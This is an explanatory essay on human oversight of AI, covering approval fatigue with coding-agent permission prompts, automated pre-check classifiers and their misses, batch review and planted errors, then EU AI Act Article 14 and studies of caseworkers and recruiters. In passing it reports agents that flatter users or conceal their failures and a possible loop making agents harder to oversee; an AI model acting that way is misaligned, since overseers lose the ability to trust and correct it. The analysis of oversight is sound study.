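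The evidence for the first part is mixed. In many experiments, people accepted a machine's wrong suggestions, and Mitchell and colleagues also cite the Polish colonoscopy study, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and developers' own complaints. None of these followed people supervising agents for several months to see whether they caught fewer errors. Anthropic's test comes closest, but it covers a single session, so it cannot distinguish tiredness, which passes overnight, from lost skill, which takes practice to regain.

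The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They have evidence for some of its links, including that users prefer and trust models that flatter them and that some agents conceal their failures, but they have no case in which training on approvals made an agent harder to oversee. Anthropic's test shows how bad such a training signal could be, because counting each approval as a success would have labelled 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as good behaviour in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues' advice to check approvals against an independent measure before training on them is sensible whether or not the loop exists.

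### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The tasks do differ, but that does not show that people can't learn the new one. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. That looks like adaptation, though the records do not show whether these users interrupted at the right moments. The point about speed is more convincing, because a habit learned from one model's mistakes may not suit the next model.

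Others say that better tools will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that people need attention to use an explanation, that explanations can make people trust a wrong answer, and that no interface can fix a shift that is too long. Hossain and colleagues' results support the case for better tools more than Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, since a better prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half. But even with the best prompt, people who had only 12 requests to judge approved a quarter of the unsafe ones, so tools of this kind are not sufficient. Mitchell and colleagues also say little about tools that take over the reviewer's job.

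The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are reliably aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. The first point is correct, but the second shows only that companies must provide oversight, not that oversight works. Their remark that different users' needs can conflict is a better argument. An agent with no harmful aims would still not know which branches the user wanted to delete. This is a good reason for agents to ask questions, but it does not show that a person should approve every command.

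### What each design expects of the person

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures that might help, most of them borrowed from other fields. The main designs available drop the assumption that the operator reads prompts without tiring, and make other assumptions about the operator instead.

| Design | The person it assumes |
|---|---|
| Fewer prompts, sorted by stakes and reversibility | Takes a prompt more seriously when prompts are rare |
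| Automated pre-checks | Sets limits in advance and can take over when the check gives up |
| Batch review | Can understand a large change after it has happened |
| Own judgement recorded first | Has an opinion before seeing the agent's, and time to record it |
| Rotation | Tires with time, but can quickly pick up a colleague's task |
| Planted errors | Pays attention if any request might be a test |

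### Fewer prompts

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. If each request tires the reviewer a little, the second system can be less safe despite more oversight. This result comes from a mathematical model, not a study of reviewers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has told the US government that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, and Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

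Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced to reduce the number of prompts, lets the agent read and search files without asking, because neither action can change anything. The agent can also edit files inside the project without asking, because developers can inspect and undo those edits with version control software, which keeps earlier versions. Only the remaining actions, such as most commands and anything that reaches outside the project, need a decision.

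In the one controlled comparison of people who saw more and fewer prompts, those who saw fewer did not do better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another saw only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

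People blocked 60 per cent of the overreach in the group that saw every action, 54 per cent in the group with the AI model and 40 per cent in the group with their own rules. The rules decided very little, because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". When the assistant then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every action. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

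Eighteen prompts are too few to produce the fatigue that builds up over a working day, and most of the overreach was mild. Yan also added people to the rules group after the first round of random assignment. The experiment undermines the assumption that people will use rare prompts well, but these limits mean it doesn't show that frequent prompts are safe.

### Automated pre-checks

For the remaining actions, auto mode uses a second AI model, a classifier, instead of asking the developer. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the developer for approval. Anthropic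 made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.

Anthropic ran the classifier on the planted commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and it blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Adding a person would have made almost no difference here, and Woods had questioned the value of a second checker who merely repeats the first one's work.

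The classifier did less well on a harder set of 52 real actions that Anthropic's employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The version described in the engineering post missed 17 per cent of them and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The user should be the best judge of whether they gave permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, though its data suggest that few people do.

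Evidence from real use also supports pre-checks, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Developers chose the mode themselves, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. A test by researchers outside Anthropic supports pre-checks too. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from. When it could block actions, the share of attacks that succeeded against one agent fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

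Auto mode still depends on a person in two situations. When control passes from the classifier to a person, that person may have seen no prompts for hours and has to work out what the agent has been doing, like Bainbridge's operator called in during an emergency. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Nobody has tested how well people do either task after a long period of automatic approval.

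### Batch review

In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together, usually as a diff showing the lines added and removed. The reviewer can see how the changes fit together and makes one decision instead of 40. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands, without looking closely. But 55 per cent of developers found large changes difficult to review, and batch review comes too late to prevent actions the agent can't undo.

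No controlled test compares batch review with approval of each action. The nearest evidence is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied people checking the record of an agent's work on the web. With the usual record, a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small but important errors. When asked to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 people working with agents ended up with a wrong answer.

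The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not noticeably more accurate, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old display. This higher confidence is a concern for batch review, because a tidy summary may persuade people that they have checked the work.

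### Recording a judgement first

A reviewer who writes down what they would do before seeing the agent's proposal cannot simply adopt the proposal. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing because they make people think before continuing. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three, in which people had to either decide before seeing an AI system's suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it. These reduced reliance on bad suggestions, but people disliked the most effective ones.

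Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions about an AI's plan with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before judging the AI's draft, some had to identify the assumptions behind its plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the work feel harder. Asking for both may have been counterproductive. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful than the one about assumptions, so designers should not rely on users' preferences to choose between such questions.

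The participants had already seen the AI's plan, so the experiment did not test a judgement recorded before seeing the plan. Nobody has tested either version on a coding agent's permission prompts. Writing down an opinion before each of 100 commands would be impractical. It is better to ask such questions about plans, since there are fewer plans than commands and developers already reject more than a third of them.

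### Rotation and planted errors

Employers could also limit how long each person reviews, or rotate people between supervising agents and programming by hand, which would keep their skills in use. Mitchell and colleagues draw on laboratory research on rest and on returning automated tasks to people, but there is no controlled test of rotation among people who supervise coding agents. The benefit of rotation may be small. Even if tiredness was the only reason Anthropic's testers became less attentive, perfect rotation would only keep them at their early rate of catching 17 per cent of dangerous commands. Each change would also bring in a reviewer who does not remember the plan.

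Planted errors target attention more directly. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to check whether screeners notice them, and an employer could insert fake dangerous commands among an agent's requests. A reviewer who missed one could be given a break or more training. Planted errors might also keep people alert by making danger seem less rare. Anthropic's experiment used planted errors to measure attention, but no controlled test with coding agents has examined whether people who regularly see planted commands catch more of the real ones.

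Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors, timing reviews or counting refusals is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to evaluate employees. Employees would then have a reason to improve their figures instead of their reviewing. For example, they could leave a prompt open while reading email to lengthen their review time, or refuse a few harmless commands to raise their refusal count.

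The figures for one person would also be unreliable. A reviewer who catches 17 per cent of planted commands will miss ten in a row about 16 per cent of the time (0.83¹⁰), and one who catches 5 per cent will do so 60 per cent of the time. Ten planted commands are therefore too few to tell the two reviewers apart. Twenty reviewers with ten commands each provide 200 results, which is enough to show whether a team is closer to 5 or 17 per cent. An employer can use that total to check whether its approval prompts work, without recording who missed what.

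## The human overseer in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The makers of a coding agent can largely decide what to expect of the person who approves its actions. European law will soon limit that freedom for AI systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) writes a model of the operator into law by listing what the person overseeing such a system must be able to do.

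The Act classifies these systems as high-risk. They include software that ranks job applicants, grades exams or helps a public authority decide who receives benefits, as well as safety components in some products. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so a deployer cannot avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer.

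### Five abilities

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The first column of the table paraphrases the five abilities, and the other columns show one way to divide up what each ability requires.

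| The overseer must be able to | The interface has to provide | The employer has to provide | The person still has to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Known weaknesses, and signs of unusual behaviour | Training, and time to monitor | Notice the signs and work out what they mean |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Output that does not present a guess as a fact | A workload that allows real checking | Keep questioning a system that is usually right |
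| Interpret the output correctly | The meaning of each score | Staff who know the subject | Apply the output to the case at hand |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | A way to reject or undo a result | Authority to do so without penalty | Judge when to do it |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop button or similar procedure | A plan for working without the system | Act in time |

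Neither article puts a duty on the individual overseer. If a reviewer misses an error, the legal question is whether the provider and the deployer had enabled that person to catch it. This is formally the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone, although Article 14 does not stop an employer from blaming the reviewer.

The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is the oddest because it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), call the division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers asymmetric. Article 14 requires the provider to make awareness possible, while Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention the bias, even though the deployer controls the workload and deadlines. Awareness may also achieve little. Most of the trained Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle had learned beforehand that the car would not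 detect it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgement and that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Article 14 avoids the first assumption by naming automation bias. It does not require the system to recognise unusual cases, so the overseer may have to find them unaided.

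### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches, two reviewers who make their mistakes independently would both confirm only 9 per cent (0.3²). If the second follows the first, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Two people can also make the same mistake because, for example, the suspect and the stranger look alike.

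The rule also reduces the share of true matches that are confirmed. If each reviewer confirms 90 per cent of true matches, two independent reviewers both confirm only 81 per cent. The Act lets EU or national law drop the second check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which a false match can do the most harm.

### Later dates and a draft standard

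The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I

Most systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that a company introduces in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, a deadline that was already in the 2024 Act.

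The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they weakened the related duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Employers must still choose competent overseers for high-risk systems.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standard on human oversight was still a draft when DIN, Germany's standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with public comments open until 7 October. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more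 openness about how the standards bodies work.

The draft is more detailed than the Act. Its contents list, published by DIN, distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It has headings for reaction time, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It also lists a clause on "Testing for automation bias" and another on keeping the two biometric reviewers independent.

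### A caseworker and a fraud flag

Suppose a city uses software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and a caseworker decides which ones to investigate. The software would probably count as high-risk if its flags can lead the city to cut or reclaim benefits. Public bodies often describe such arrangements in reassuring terms. For example, a public register entry for Avola, a decision-support tool, stressed that caseworkers have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) called this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may defer to a tool that seems merely to apply the law. The criticism is based on the register and earlier research, not on observations of caseworkers, so it does not measure how often they defer.

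To find out whether the interface gives caseworkers the five abilities, the city would need evidence of what they do. A training attendance list is weak evidence that they understand the software's limits. The city could instead show them old claims and ask which ones the software is likely to get wrong. If they do no better than chance, they do not know its weaknesses. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) recommends training exercises based on known failures, which would serve as a test if someone recorded the answers.

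Interpretation is easier to check. Suppose that 200 of the city's 10,000 claimants commit fraud and that the software flags 502 people, 120 of them correctly. A flagged claimant then has a 24 per cent chance of having committed fraud. Caseworkers who think a flag means "probably guilty" have misread it, and asking them a few questions would reveal this. The interface could help by stating that about three in four flags are wrong.

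To measure automation bias, the city might show caseworkers the same files with and without a flag and see how much their judgements change. Some change is justified, because the flag raises the chance of fraud from 2 to 24 per cent. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, nobody can call a decision biased without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. The city could use old files that investigators have already resolved, and count how many wrong flags the caseworkers clear and how many correct ones they uphold, although any fraud the investigators missed would be counted as honest.

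Whether people use an override button matters more than whether one exists. If accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, caseworkers may accept flags they believe are wrong. Testers could ask caseworkers privately what they think of each flag and compare the answers with what they do. A large gap would suggest that caseworkers lack authority rather than knowledge. To test the stop button, the city could hold a drill and check that payments continue and no automatic letters go out.

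### What the caseworker cannot see

Article 14 also covers risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, which are harder for the caseworker to address. Suppose fraud is equally common in two groups of claimants, but the software flags honest members of the smaller group two and a half times as often as honest members of the larger group.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
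| Honest claimants | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 235 (3%) | 147 (7.5%) |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 96 of 160 | 24 of 40 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 71% | 86% |
| Honest claimants still suspected if review clears 80% of wrong flags | 47 (0.6%) | 29 (1.5%) |

A caseworker who sees only flagged claims doesn't see the honest people the software left alone, and so can't work out that it flags 3 per cent of honest people in one group and 7.5 per cent in the other. In a batch of 30 flags, about 14 of the 20 from the larger group and 9 of the 10 from the smaller would be wrong, a difference few people would notice in a week's work.

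The last row shows that even noticing individual errors would not be enough. This caseworker is impartial and good at the job, and spares about 300 honest people an investigation. But honest members of the smaller group are still two and a half times as likely to be investigated. To correct this, someone has to compare the groups' rates and change the software. An interface could display the rates, but the city would first have to collect data on the groups and decide which ones to compare.

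### Overseers of hiring and lending advice

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much the same problem with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system built to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias.

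The overseers accepted fair and unfair advice equally, which in signal detection terms suggests that they had almost no sensitivity to the difference. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that worked on the project, reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so blind trust was apparently not the cause. Someone who ignores the advice shows no automation bias and fully uses the power to override, but may still discriminate because of their own prejudices. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

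A study of recruiters at work had more favourable results. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, recruiters first saw a list of candidates recommended by an AI system. They could work through the list or skip it before searching the database of over 180,000 CVs themselves. Kaya and Bogers compared how evenly each method treated women and men with suitable qualifications.

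Lists that recruiters compiled by hand were fairer than the AI's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who had looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people. Recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly by how hard the vacancy seemed, so easier vacancies or different industries may explain some of the result. Kaya also works for Jobindex, which has an interest in its own system.

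The two studies differ in what the person could do. At Jobindex, recruiters could add candidates the AI had missed, as well as accept or reject its suggestions. The database also hid names, photographs and gender, which made it harder for recruiters to act on prejudice. Article 14 requires neither feature. It gives the overseer power over the system's output but no right to see the cases the system left out.

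More experienced staff may not solve the problem. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, apparently because they stopped making an effort. An employer who picks overseers by years of service would meet the usual idea of competence but might not get better oversight.

### Green's critique

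Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, challenged rules of this kind before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they depended on people being able to judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes. The available evidence suggested that people could not do this reliably.

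His second point is that if oversight does not work, requiring it can make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will catch the errors. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong. In the benefit claims example, the city might never have bought software whose flags are wrong three times out of four without a caseworker to make it look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to support any proposed oversight with evidence, and to submit both to public approval.

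Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee effectively, whereas the rules Green criticised only tell an agency to put a person in the loop. Oversight also supplements the Act's rules on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met them, so a provider could not defend an inaccurate system by pointing to the reviewer.

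They can also reply that the duty is testable. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing it. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have heard about automation bias. This takes little effort, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers detect no bad outputs. The alternative is to have overseers work with the system for a set time and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

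Such tests need people trained in experimental methods, and the results may not hold in another office or after a software update. Small companies may be unable to afford the tests. Tests of fairness also need an agreed standard, and the various definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

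The strength of this reply therefore depends on the tests that people actually run. Article 14 does not require anyone to test overseers or specify what happens if they fail, and the clause in the draft standard is not yet binding. While the Act was still being negotiated, the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) proposed that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it does not prevent harm or makes the harm worse. This is close to Green's own demand for evidence. If European regulators adopted the proposal, most of his objection to Article 14 would no longer apply, but some of the systems that the article is supposed to make acceptable might have to be ruled out.

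### Twelve people design their own oversight

Article 14 was written without input from overseers on what they need. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 people with experience of grading students' work what they would need as overseers. Half were computer scientists and half were psychologists. They met in groups of three for two two-hour sessions. An AI system had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to check the grades. They then discussed what had helped or hindered them, and in the second session they drew an interface on paper.

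Most of them began by grading every answer again and comparing the result with the AI's. With 82 answers to check in 20 minutes, they had less than 15 seconds for each, which was far too little, and they found this frustrating. Afterwards they thought of better methods, such as checking answers with full or no points, where they expected the AI to be weakest, or checking students who had only just failed. Some preferred to check the answers that were easiest or most fun, which might miss the errors that matter.

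Their discussions produced four needs:

| What the participants wanted | Nearest legal requirement |
|---|---|
| To know what their role is and what they are responsible for | None in Article 14, though the training in Article 26 could cover it |
| To understand the AI's strengths, weaknesses and reasoning | Understanding limits and interpreting output, in Article 14 |
| To contribute something meaningful | None |
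| To have contact with other overseers, the students and the AI | None, unless it counts as support under Article 26 |

Faas and colleagues connected these needs to SMART, a model from organisational psychology. In this model, good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. They used both the needs and the model to derive 12 points for designers to consider, such as offering varied cases, showing what difference an overseer's corrections made, and keeping the amount of checking manageable.

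The law and the participants therefore agree mainly on knowledge. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* argues that an overseer also needs the power to intervene, control over their own attention, and the intention to do the job properly. Article 14 covers power thoroughly, attention only briefly, and motivation not at all. Some participants felt bored, tired or useless after 20 minutes, which suggests that a person who is able to oversee a system may not want to.

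The participants' wishes are not a reliable guide to good oversight either. Two groups wanted a friendlier AI, one with a human name and the other with a penguin that danced at good answers. Faas and colleagues caution that such features may increase bias and over-reliance. None of the participants had to use their designs, and the study did not measure how many grading errors they caught. They were also young academics doing a short, unfamiliar task, not staff who would do it every week.

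Several participants removed the button for accepting each grade, and some gave up correcting grades directly, because these controls drew them back into grading. One group would have asked the AI to grade the answer again. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override or reverse the output in any particular case, so a system that only let overseers ask the AI to try again would probably not meet this requirement. A designer could keep the override but put it on a separate screen from the list of grades, and then test whether overseers still use it when a grade is wrong.
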